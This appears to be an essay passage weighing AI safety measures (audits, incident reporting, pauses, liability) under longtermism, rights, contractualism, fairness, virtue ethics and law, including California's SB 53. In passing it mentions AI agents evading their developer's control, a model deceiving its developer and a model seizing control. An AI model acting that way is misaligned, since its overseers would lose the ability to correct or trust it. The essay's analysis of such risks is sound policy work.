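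In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that even a modest chance of lasting safety is enough for future people to outweigh those alive now. If there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce the risk to almost nothing, and a 10% chance that it would survive long enough to do so, the future is a hundredth as valuable in expectation as it would be if safety were guaranteed. In the example, the measure would still save about a million people in expectation, 120 times the expected number saved among people alive now.

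*Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that nobody knows the annual risk of extinction. If it were certain to be 0.1%, humanity would have less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. But if it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, the chance of lasting that long is about 18%, almost all of it from the possibility that the lower figure is right. This uncertainty is a good reason not to be confident that the future will be short.

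The replies have a drawback for longtermists, though. Both suggest that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for instance by controlling every other threat. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post pointed out that this makes the argument much less attractive to people who don't believe in superintelligence. Thorstad's critique sets aside the appeal to AI, but *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) suggests that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak.

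Another commenter proposed a different route, in which a civilisation spreads across several star systems and so becomes very hard to destroy. Uncertainty about the rate of risk doesn't depend on superintelligence either. So a sceptic about superintelligence can still think future people add a great deal to the expected harm, but has less reason to accept the largest estimates.

### The problem of asking too much

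At $10 million a life, the 100 million lives saved on the undiscounted view would be worth $1,000 trillion, or about eight years of world output. It would apparently be worth giving up nearly everything the world produces for eight years to lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. Shulman and Thornley say that an argument with this implication goes too far. Longtermists usually want governments to do more to prevent catastrophes, but this argument implies that governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk.

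Shulman and Thornley describe what this could involve. Governments could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that posed even very small risks. They could build colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. To fund these measures, they would have to raise taxes and cut spending on things like pensions, medical care and parks. A democratic government that tried this would lose most of its support, and Shulman and Thornley also see clear moral objections to forcing it on people who reject it.

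They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and claim that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each new measure has less risk left to remove. They imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance that it destroys civilisation, which makes the overall risk 1%. Safer research could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the overall risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

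This gives longtermists little reason to stop there. With 100 trillion lives at stake, that last quarter of a percentage point amounts to 250 billion of them. Shulman and Thornley's better argument is that a policy most citizens accept could remove much of the risk, while a more demanding one would probably never pass.

Ord disagrees that longtermism has to demand too much sacrifice. He thinks many moral views already treat the end of humanity as especially bad. Someone might feel part of a chain of about 10,000 generations and think it would be terrible for hers to break it. That reason is based on the past, so it doesn't grow with the number of people who might live in the future. Ord also points out that people can value future lives equally and still limit how much anyone must sacrifice for them. He suggests a long-term spending target of 1% of world output. For the United States, that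 would be about $290 billion a year, which is roughly seven times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package but still affordable.

Thornley accepts that some longtermist arguments don't recommend too much spending. But he worries that they don't help a government decide when to stop spending, because they don't specify how much risk reduction $1 billion should buy.

Ord is right that longtermists aren't committed to unlimited sacrifice, but Thornley's question still needs an answer. One possible answer is in Shulman and Thornley's chapter, where they say cost-benefit analysis should include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. US officials have similarly counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. An analysis could also count what a citizen moved by Ord's chain of generations would pay to protect future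 people.

### Which measures need future people

Of the measures considered so far, a refuge is the one whose justification most clearly depends on counting future people. Suppose a refuge costs $10 billion and houses 10,000 people, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that would kill everyone outside it. The refuge would save ten people in expectation, at $1 billion each. It would fail any cost-benefit test that counts only people alive now.

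Now suppose the survivors would have a one in ten chance of rebuilding civilisation. If the rebuilt world would have 100 trillion future people, the refuge would save ten billion lives in expectation, at $1 each. Even with a 20% risk of extinction in every later century, it would save about four million lives, at $2,500 each. So the case for a refuge depends on counting future people, but not on there being an astronomical number of them. A refuge would be a poor defence against a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably find it.

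Shulman and Thornley call refuges *pure longtermist goods* because they do little for people alive now. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for such goods, that would raise $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

The case for accepting very long delays in return for small reductions in risk also depends on longtermism. A century-long pause would outlast most people alive today, who would lose whatever benefits AI might have brought them. A long pause can still be in their interests if the danger is great enough or if they expect little from AI. But only someone who gives great weight to the distant future could accept Bostrom's trade of a ten-million-year delay for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk.

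Short pauses are different, because people alive now could benefit from them. To be worthwhile, the one-year pause considered earlier had to cut the chance of everyone in the country dying by about 0.14 percentage points. If humanity instead lost one year of a million-year future, a cut of about one in a million would be enough, which is 1,400 times smaller. Longtermism therefore makes a short pause much easier to justify, but someone who rejects longtermism can still support a pause if the risk is high and the time would be used well.

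Supporting incident reports, audits and a modest research budget doesn't require longtermism, because even on the strictest person-affecting view they can be worth their cost if they protect enough people alive today.

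## Testing the case against rights, consent and fairness

Cost-benefit analysis and longtermism both add up the harms and compare the total with the benefits, though they differ over whose lives count. Under many other ethical theories, whether a decision is justified depends instead on whether it violated anyone's rights, whether each person it affected could accept it, or who had the authority to make it. On these theories, a sceptic who thinks the total harm from AI will be small may still have reason to support a safety measure.

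### Risks that nobody agreed to

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge just as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save his three passengers five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would obviously refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has even more reason not to release a model that might seize control, because far more people could die, nobody knows the odds, and the company hasn't asked the people it would put at risk.

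His argument about AI assumes superintelligence, but the driver's offer is reckless even though only four people are in the car.

Häggström was writing about GPT-5, which OpenAI released that same month without any such disaster, but that outcome doesn't show the risk was acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing under a very heavy load. If the people in charge don't reinforce it and it happens to hold, most of us would still think they made the wrong decision.

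Suppose the driver jumps the gap while his passengers are asleep, lands safely and never tells them. In the 1990s the philosopher David McCarthy argued that people have a right not to have risks of harm imposed on them. If he is right, the driver wronged his passengers even though nobody was hurt. An AI developer could likewise wrong people just by exposing them to a risk, even one as ordinary as a chatbot recommending the wrong dose of a medicine.

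Taken literally, though, such a right would forbid almost everything. Anyone who drives slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die, so each resident of a town could forbid all the others to drive there. Philosophers call this the *problem of paralysis*. Ignoring risks below some minimum probability would avoid it, but Robert Nozick raised a difficulty with this in 1974. Stealing a pin violates the owner's rights however little the pin is worth, so it is hard to see why a risk should have to reach some minimum probability before it violates anyone's rights.

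Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, suggests rounding the expected harm instead of the probability. If anything below a thousandth of an expected death rounds to zero, someone may drive to the supermarket at a 1 in 10 million risk of killing a pedestrian. But a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all 8.3 billion people amounts to 830 expected deaths, so that risk can't be ignored. Even an absolute duty not to kill therefore depends on the size of the harm once it covers risks.

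The rule must also cover repeated risks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction for what AI might achieve. Häggström points out that if every new model carried that risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases. (The chance passes 50% at the 35th.) Barrington proposes allowing less risk to anyone who has already taken some. Because several companies release models, a regulator could apply this only by keeping track of all of them.

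### What might justify the risk

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson keeps the right not to be exposed to risk, but makes an exception when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. For example, you and I endanger each other by driving, but we both get to work.

Much ordinary AI passes this test. A commuter whose navigation app occasionally sends her the wrong way still gains more from the app than she loses. Grok's image tool fails the test for the women it was used to undress, because they bore the risk of a tool that other people enjoyed. Any benefits these women get from image software in other ways don't justify that risk, because X could have offered those benefits with much less of it, as its later restrictions partly showed.

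Judith Jarvis Thomson set a different condition in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). A right may be infringed only if at least one person gains sufficiently more than the holder of the right loses, and small benefits to many people can't be added together to meet that condition. On this view, if an AI system puts one person in serious danger, saving a million office workers ten minutes each doesn't justify it, but curing a dying patient might. In McCarthy's version, the good required rises in proportion to the risk, so a very small risk needs only a small benefit.

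People who impose risks have rights too, and *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) argues that an ethics of risk has to consider both them and the people exposed to the risks. A pause in AI training would restrict what researchers may do with their own computers, so its supporters owe them a justification, just as developers owe one to the public.

Developers could also compensate the people they harm. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer argues that banning highly beneficial but risky activities would have severe drawbacks, and that compensating victims is a large part of any reasonable compromise. Compensation requires someone to establish who was harmed and how. People can't claim for a harm if they don't know that AI helped cause it, which is a good reason to make incident reports compulsory.

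Compensation works less well as harms get larger. Nobody can compensate the dead, although a company can pay their families. No AI developer could afford to pay for a million deaths at the usual value of a statistical life, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to pay. The case for preventing a harm rather than paying for it afterwards therefore gets stronger as the harm grows, even for harms far smaller than extinction.

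### Judging by prospects or by victims

In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if someone it affects could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Each person may object only on her own behalf, and nobody may add the objections together. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. Ann should be saved however many people would get headaches, because none of them would lose nearly as much as she would.

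Contractualists disagree about what counts as a person's objection when the outcome is uncertain. Johann Frick judges *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anyone acts, so a 1% risk of death counts as a hundredth of a death. The alternative is to judge *ex post*, by what happens to the people who end up worst off. Rüger compares the two views with a vaccine example that adapts easily to AI.

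Suppose a million patients have a fatal infection. The existing drug saves them all but leaves each of them deaf in one ear. An AI system has designed a drug that gives each patient a 99.9% chance of recovering completely and a 0.1% chance of dying. The health service can buy only one of the two. Let a healthy life be worth 10, a life with one deaf ear 9, and death 0. With the new drug, each patient's prospects are worth

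0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

compared with 9 for the existing drug. Judged by prospects, the health service should buy the new one. But about 1,000 patients will die, and it is practically certain that at least one will. Judged by victims, each of them loses 9, while nobody loses more than 1 with the existing drug, so the health service should keep it.

Frick argues that a doctor with a single patient would choose the new drug for her. A health service that chooses it for a million patients can tell each of them that it did what was best for her, which it couldn't say if it refused the drug. Judging a choice by what its victims lose also brings back the problem of paralysis. In a country of millions, driving is bound to kill someone, and hardly anyone would lose as much by staying at home as that person does.

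Rüger objects that Frick's view makes the right decision depend on what the health service happens to know. Suppose the new drug fails only in people with a certain gene, and exactly 1,000 of the patients have it. If the health service has a list of their names, those patients face certain death, and Frick's view forbids buying the drug for everyone. If a computer failure wipes the list, each patient again has a 0.1% chance of dying, and Frick's view permits the purchase, even though the same people die. Rüger thinks that losing a list can't turn a wrong decision into a right one, and concludes that contractualists should amend the *ex post* view instead.

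| Choice | Judged by prospects | Judged by victims |
|---|---|---|
| New drug, each patient has a 0.1% chance of dying | Permitted | Forbidden |
| New drug, 1,000 named patients will die | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| New drug, 1,000 patients will die but the list is lost | Permitted | Forbidden |

This matters for audits because an audit can produce the list. A developer that never checks whether its diagnostic software fails for a particular group can tell every patient that her chance of a wrong diagnosis is small. Frick answers that ignorance is an excuse only if finding out would have cost more than the developer could reasonably be expected to spend. Comparing error rates between groups usually costs little. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead proposes discounting each objection by the objective risk rather than by what the decision-maker believes. On a natural reading, the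 patients with the gene were never at a 0.1% risk, so losing the list would make no difference.

In Frick's view, the size of a disaster matters only insofar as it affects each person's chance of being harmed. The new drug causes about 1,000 deaths. A 1 in 8.3 million chance of killing everyone on Earth also amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, so the two are equally bad by a cost-benefit test that counts only deaths. But each patient's risk from the drug is 8,300 times as high as each person's risk from the catastrophe, so in Frick's view the patients have a far stronger objection.

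### What extinction takes from people

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent many people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, kill or hurt people who already exist, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. Someone who is never born bears no burden, so nobody owes them a justification.

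On a person-affecting view, an AI system that killed everyone would wrong only people who were already alive. If humanity instead died out because people happily chose AI companions over having children, it would be hard to say whom they had wronged.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, think she reaches her conclusion too quickly. They borrow an idea from Derek Parfit's last paper, that existing can be good for a person even though never existing would not have been worse for that person. Someone we could have created would be glad to be alive. Beard and Kaczmarek see no reason why contractualists should count burdens but ignore benefits like this one.

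They don't treat never being born as a burden, because then almost anything we did would wrong the countless people it prevented from existing. They also argue that a claim to be created need not be as strong as an existing person's claim to be helped, which leaves it unclear how much weight a claim to be created should have. Even if they are right, longtermists need more than this argument provides, because contractualists don't add claims together. 100 trillion possible people would have no more weight than the one among them with the strongest claim.

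### Who bears the harm and who decides

Fairness can matter even when the unfair option has the lower expected harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing each of 100 people to a 1% chance. The first option has fewer expected deaths, 0.9 instead of 1, yet many people would think it wrong to concentrate the risk on one person.

Some of the best-known criticism of AI concerns unfairness that researchers have already measured. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people as male or female from photographs of their faces. The programs did worst on darker-skinned women, and one misclassified 34.7% of them. None misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The women can object to this without predicting anything about future AI, and their objection doesn't depend on the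 total harm the errors cause.

The study is also evidence that audits can work. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a paper published in 2019, all three companies had released new versions, and the errors for darker-skinned women had fallen sharply. Accuracy isn't enough to make a system fair, though, because the police could use an error-free face-recognition system to watch only poor neighbourhoods.

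Replying in March 2023 to the open letter that called for a pause, Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued more broadly that the real harms came from what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted transparency and accountability. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue similarly in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, though they say they take long-term risks seriously too. They think the extreme positions in the debate about superintelligence make it harder to govern AI well.

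The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom helps explain another problem with concentrated power. One person *dominates* another if he can interfere in her choices whenever he likes, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is still not free. So a benefits office dominates a family if it can cut off their income on the advice of software that nobody can question, even in years when it makes no mistakes. This objection depends much less on the expected harm than on how much power someone has and whether anyone can check it. A superintelligence controlled by one company would be the extreme case, but the benefits office is enough to trigger the duty.

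Audits and rights of appeal reduce domination because they make powerful people answer to others. A pause might not, if the company that pauses also decides when it is safe to start again, as OpenAI did when it stopped some of its training in 2026.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) objects to letting a small group gamble with the future of civilisation. The essay assumes that AI could soon be capable of causing human extinction, but its objection about who decides would apply to smaller gambles too. One of its remedies, that the US government could eventually block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies, is much less attractive. Officials who could exclude people from their work because of their moral beliefs would have just the kind of power the essay opposes.

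Proper consent is hard to define. Doctors need the consent of each patient, but Häggström accepts that if everyone had a veto over large engineering projects, technological progress would stop. Hansson thinks anything weaker than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This would be better than letting companies decide, but American voters can't consent for people in Kenya who would face the same danger.

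### Recklessness

Dropping a brick from a tall building without checking who is below is wrong even if the street turns out to be empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that the morality of risk involves more than probabilities and outcomes. Virtue ethicists judge acts by the character they express, so they would fault the person who dropped the brick for being reckless.

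Shannon Vallor applies virtue ethics to new technologies in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016). She argues that nobody can foresee how these technologies will change people's lives, so fixed rules and calculations of consequences are unreliable guides, and people need good habits of judgement instead. Two of the virtues she discusses are courage, which for her includes fearing the right things to the right degree, and humility about the limits of our knowledge. If nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, developers therefore have a reason to be more careful.

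Humility requires learning from accidents even after careful testing, as engineers did with airbags. They ran simulated crashes with dummies of many sizes, including infant-sized ones, before carmakers introduced airbags widely around 1990. Airbags still injured many people, mostly slightly. Engineers then studied real accidents and made such injuries rarer and less severe. Compulsory incident reports would let AI developers reduce harm in the same way.

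A virtuous developer would also take more care when more people could die, so the size of the harm matters. But virtue ethics doesn't much help a finance minister decide whether to spend $1 billion or $10 billion on research. It also doesn't always favour caution. Someone who refuses a dying patient a promising drug for fear of being blamed is a coward, and the same could be true of a government that bans useful AI.

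### The duty to protect life

Human-rights law already requires governments to protect people from some dangers that others create. In 1993, two years after experts had warned of the danger, a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby houses and killed 39 people. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act. That reasoning does not depend on the kind of technology involved, so a government that ignored a specific warning about AI in hospitals could face a similar claim.

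Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, want to extend this duty to human extinction. Their argument has three main steps:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse a state from acting against a threat of serious and irreversible harm.
2. The right to life requires states to act against threats to life.
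3. AI might cause human extinction, so states must regulate it even though nobody knows how likely this is.

The first step is the most open to legal challenge, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires. The third step also needs more support. They rely on general agreement that the risk isn't zero, but the same is true of countless other dangers, and no state could regulate them all. A court would want evidence of a real danger. When the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2024 that Switzerland had done too little about climate change, it could rely on a strong scientific consensus. There is no such consensus about extinction caused by AI.

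Druzin and colleagues discuss scenarios that involve superintelligence, but governments' legal duty is easier to establish without it, because engineered pathogens and attacks on hospitals are closer to the dangers that courts already recognise. Governments would also have a good deal of choice about how to meet the duty, so it supports audits and reporting rules without requiring a pause.

The Catholic Church's concern about AI starts from human dignity. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note published in January 2025, holds that human intelligence is closely connected to having a body and relationships, and that AI only imitates some of its functions. Moral responsibility therefore always stays with people. The Vatican warns against presenting an AI system as a person and against concentrating power over AI in a few companies. It is especially concerned about weapons that choose and attack targets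 without human control, which it says could threaten the survival of whole regions or even humanity.

None of this depends on a belief in superintelligence. Deceiving a lonely person into thinking a chatbot loves him would violate his dignity even if it happened only once. But the concern about weapons grows with the number of people they could kill. Someone who isn't Catholic can accept much of the argument, since human-rights law also appeals to dignity, though the note's account of the soul will persuade fewer people.

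### Where these views demand less

Ethical theories that don't add up harms can also be more permissive than cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a pause would remove a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, but would deny 10,000 dying patients a drug that gives each of them a 5% chance of survival. In expectation, the pause would save 83 million people and result in 500 more deaths among the patients, so it would easily pass a cost-benefit test.

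Under Frick's version of contractualism, the pause would be wrong. Each healthy person can object to a 1% risk of death if development goes ahead, but each patient can object to losing nearly a 5% chance of life if it stops. The patients' objection is stronger, so it prevails however many people are on the other side. I doubt many contractualists would welcome that conclusion, and it seems a better reason to doubt the theory than to oppose the pause.

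Small losses to many people are another example. If an AI-assisted billing scam took $50 each from 20 million people, the total would be $1 billion, and a rule that prevented half of it for $100 million would be well worth its cost. But a contractualist compares individual losses, not totals. If the rule put the owner of a small software firm out of business, his objection could outweigh any single victim's, since no victim lost more than $50.

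Consent can make a risk permissible even when a cost-benefit test would reject it. If 1,000 well-informed adults volunteer to try a dangerous AI-designed drug, they waive their right not to face the danger, and this can make the trial permissible even if it does more harm than good. Rights also limit what governments may do to prevent harm. The cheapest way to enforce a pause on AI development might be to read everyone's messages and search private homes for computer chips. Someone who takes rights seriously would refuse to do this unless the danger were extreme.

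Public research funding is the hardest measure to justify by appeal to rights. A developer that endangers people may violate their rights, but a government that declines to pay for research usually doesn't, unless it has a duty to protect people and no better way to do so.

The table applies each view to the three measures. None of the verdicts requires superintelligence. Those marked "size matters" depend on how large the harm could be.

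| View | Incident reports and audits | Public safety research | Pause in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights against risk | Yes, if people face risks without a fair return | Weak support | Only against a grave risk; size matters |
| Contractualism, judged by prospects | Yes, if checking is cheap | Yes, if it clearly lowers someone's risk | Only if each person's risk is high enough; size matters through that risk alone |
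| Contractualism, judged by victims | Yes, one likely victim is enough | Yes, if it would probably save someone | Unclear if the disaster probably won't happen |
| Justice and freedom from domination | Yes, unfair treatment or unchecked power is enough | Yes, if it is independent of the companies | Only if the companies don't control it |
| Virtue ethics | Yes, a careful developer checks | Yes, but with no guide to the budget | If carrying on would be reckless; size matters |
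| Human-rights law | Yes, for a foreseeable danger to life | One way to meet the duty | Only if proportionate to the danger; size matters |
| Catholic teaching in *Antiqua et Nova* | Yes, people must remain accountable | Yes, if it serves the common good | No general case; stronger for autonomous weapons, where size matters |

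## Choosing measures when people disagree about the danger

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still want the same law. In 2025, supporters of SB 53, a California bill on frontier models, included a service workers' union, a state oversight commission and several groups worried that AI could go rogue, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The state Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7, according to a California Legislature analysis.

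People who disagree about the danger may support the same law because a single rule can reduce several harms, or because the law combines rules that different people want. SB 53 makes developers report dangerous incidents, protects employees who raise concerns, and sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster. A union could want the employee protections without a view on rogue AI. Support for such a law may disappear if an amendment removes the part one side wants most, so a rule that both sides want is a safer basis for cooperation.

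### Sorting the measures

We can find out who can support a measure by asking two questions. The first is whether it would still be worth adopting if AI never did anything worse than it does now. The second is whether it would still be worth adopting if the present harms vanished and only the risk of severe harm remained.

| Measure | Case from present harms alone | Case from future severe harms alone | Who can back it |
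|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows which products hurt people, and how | Reveals near misses before a disaster | Both camps |
| Independent audits | Find faults that victims can't see | Check developers' claims about weapons and hacking | Both camps |
| Liability | Compensates victims and makes defects expensive | Gives developers a reason to avoid disasters | Both camps |
| Security | Protects private data and keeps agents contained | Stops thieves from copying a dangerous model | Both camps |
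| Evaluation before release | Catches an image tool that undresses people | Catches a model that helps to make a pathogen | Both camps |
| Public safety research | Helps to detect fakes and manipulation | Helps to control more capable systems | Both camps, for different projects |
| Bias audits | Find groups for whom a system fails more often | Weak and indirect | Mainly people concerned with present harms |
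| Limits on training | Weak, since existing models cause the harm | Keep a more dangerous model from existing | People who forecast severe harm |
| A pause in training | Weak, for the same reason | Gives researchers and governments time | People who forecast severe harm |

The case for liability depends least on forecasts of harm. A developer pays only if its product hurts someone, so a sceptic who expects few disasters should also expect few large claims. Someone who expects a disaster will probably think liability alone is inadequate, because no developer could pay for a million deaths, and may also want compulsory insurance.

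People who disagree about the danger can agree that AI models should be audited, but they will disagree about what the auditor should test. An auditor with two weeks can compare a model's error rates for men and women, or try to make the model design a weapon, but may not have time to do both well. They will also disagree about what should happen when a model fails an evaluation before release. A sceptic may accept a published warning, since developers can fix many faults after release, while someone who fears an engineered pandemic will want the government to block the release.

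Bias audits are in the present-harm group because finding that a hiring program rejects too many women does almost nothing to prevent a pandemic. People who mainly fear extinction still have indirect reasons to care about these audits. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the harms of existing AI may make other existential risks worse. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that fairness, accountability and transparency could become matters of human survival if AI gains much more influence over the world. But neither argument shows that a bias audit is a good use of money for people whose main concern is extinction.

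A cap on training the next model would not change Grok, voice-cloning tools or benefit-fraud software, so justifying one requires a forecast of what the next model could do. If that model could guide a small team through making a pandemic virus, that would be reason enough for a limit, even if it fell short of superintelligence.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

People who agree on incident reporting still have to agree on what an incident is. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of three ways:

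1. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same definition. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models without setting a minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

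| Law | Harm that defines its object | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, before amendment | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Required |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | As in California | Not required |
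| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Virtually as in California | Required every year |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Significant harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | Not required, but developers must test their models |

None of these laws assumes superintelligence. The three state laws identify a frontier model by whether its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The EU presumes that a model trained with more than a tenth of that is capable enough to pose a systemic risk. Expert-level help with a weapon doesn't require superintelligence, since human experts can already give it, and OpenAI's agents evaded their developer's control in July 2026 without being superintelligent.

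The laws don't assume a danger of extinction either. People can think extinction very unlikely and still expect harm on the scale that these laws address, as the superforecasters' answers show.

The state definitions cover present harms poorly, though. AI-assisted fraud consists of thousands of separate thefts, so the losses don't come from a single incident. Grok's sexual images killed nobody and damaged no property. Even the Hugging Face breach might not have to be reported under SB 53. Because nobody was hurt, it would count only if a model had deceived its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

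The reports will also contain less than researchers need. A developer has 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. On the form, the developer gives the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The form has no field for how many people used the model, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. The public will see only a yearly summary without names.

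The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader. It includes a single death, serious harm to one person's health and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A chatbot's part in one suicide could qualify, as could a discriminatory decision about benefits. So someone who cares mainly about present harms has more reason to support the EU's approach to reporting than California's.

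Lawmakers also disagreed about audits and blocking releases. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 deaths or injuries and required audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law does not require audits. New York's original act banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act dropped both this ban and the audit requirement. Illinois then became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The Illinois and New York laws take effect in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether the Illinois audits work.

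### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

Some critics think the attention that goes to catastrophes comes at the expense of AI's present victims. A *Nature* editorial from 2023, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, declared that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks instead. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with two premises:

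1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies to turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.

The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms depends on whether the supposed effects of that talk exist, whether the talk causes them, and whether they would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives were prominent in policy on their own industries while playing down the risks. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them. In 2024, for example, Google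 stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones.

Swoboda and colleagues' example of a politician is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The example is now dated, because Newsom signed a catastrophic-risk bill, SB 53, a year later. But SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws California passed in that round, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination and consumer protection, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

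The second premise fails if concern about one harm attracts attention to others. Swoboda and colleagues think this often happens, though they allow for some distraction. For example, a developer might remove biased material from its training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he isn't a neutral judge. Their conclusion that the distraction claims are largely unsupported is still fair, but it doesn't show that talk of existential risk caused no distraction.

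### What three experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned people to read five news items about existential risks, five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

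Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. In the first experiment, the items about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and the effect was almost the same in the third experiment. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall, and in every group of the third experiment people thought these harms more likely than existential ones.

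One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing several hypotheses. The third experiment found a small rise instead, which could easily have been chance. That makes a general effect unlikely, but the third experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

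The experiments provide good evidence that reading a few alarming articles doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but much less evidence about institutions. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose its subject. Reading five short items is also very different from being lobbied for years by well-funded groups. Hoes's summary is more careful than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

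Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, 90 of them on present harms. After warnings about extinction, it spends 160 hours on AI, 100 of them on present harms. The share for present harms has fallen from 90% to about 63%, but the time has increased. If the time had fallen to 80 hours, critics who say the warnings distract from present harms would be right. To test their argument, researchers would have to estimate how much time or money present harms would have received without the warnings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the experiments, describes the effect on funding and regulatory attention as an open question.

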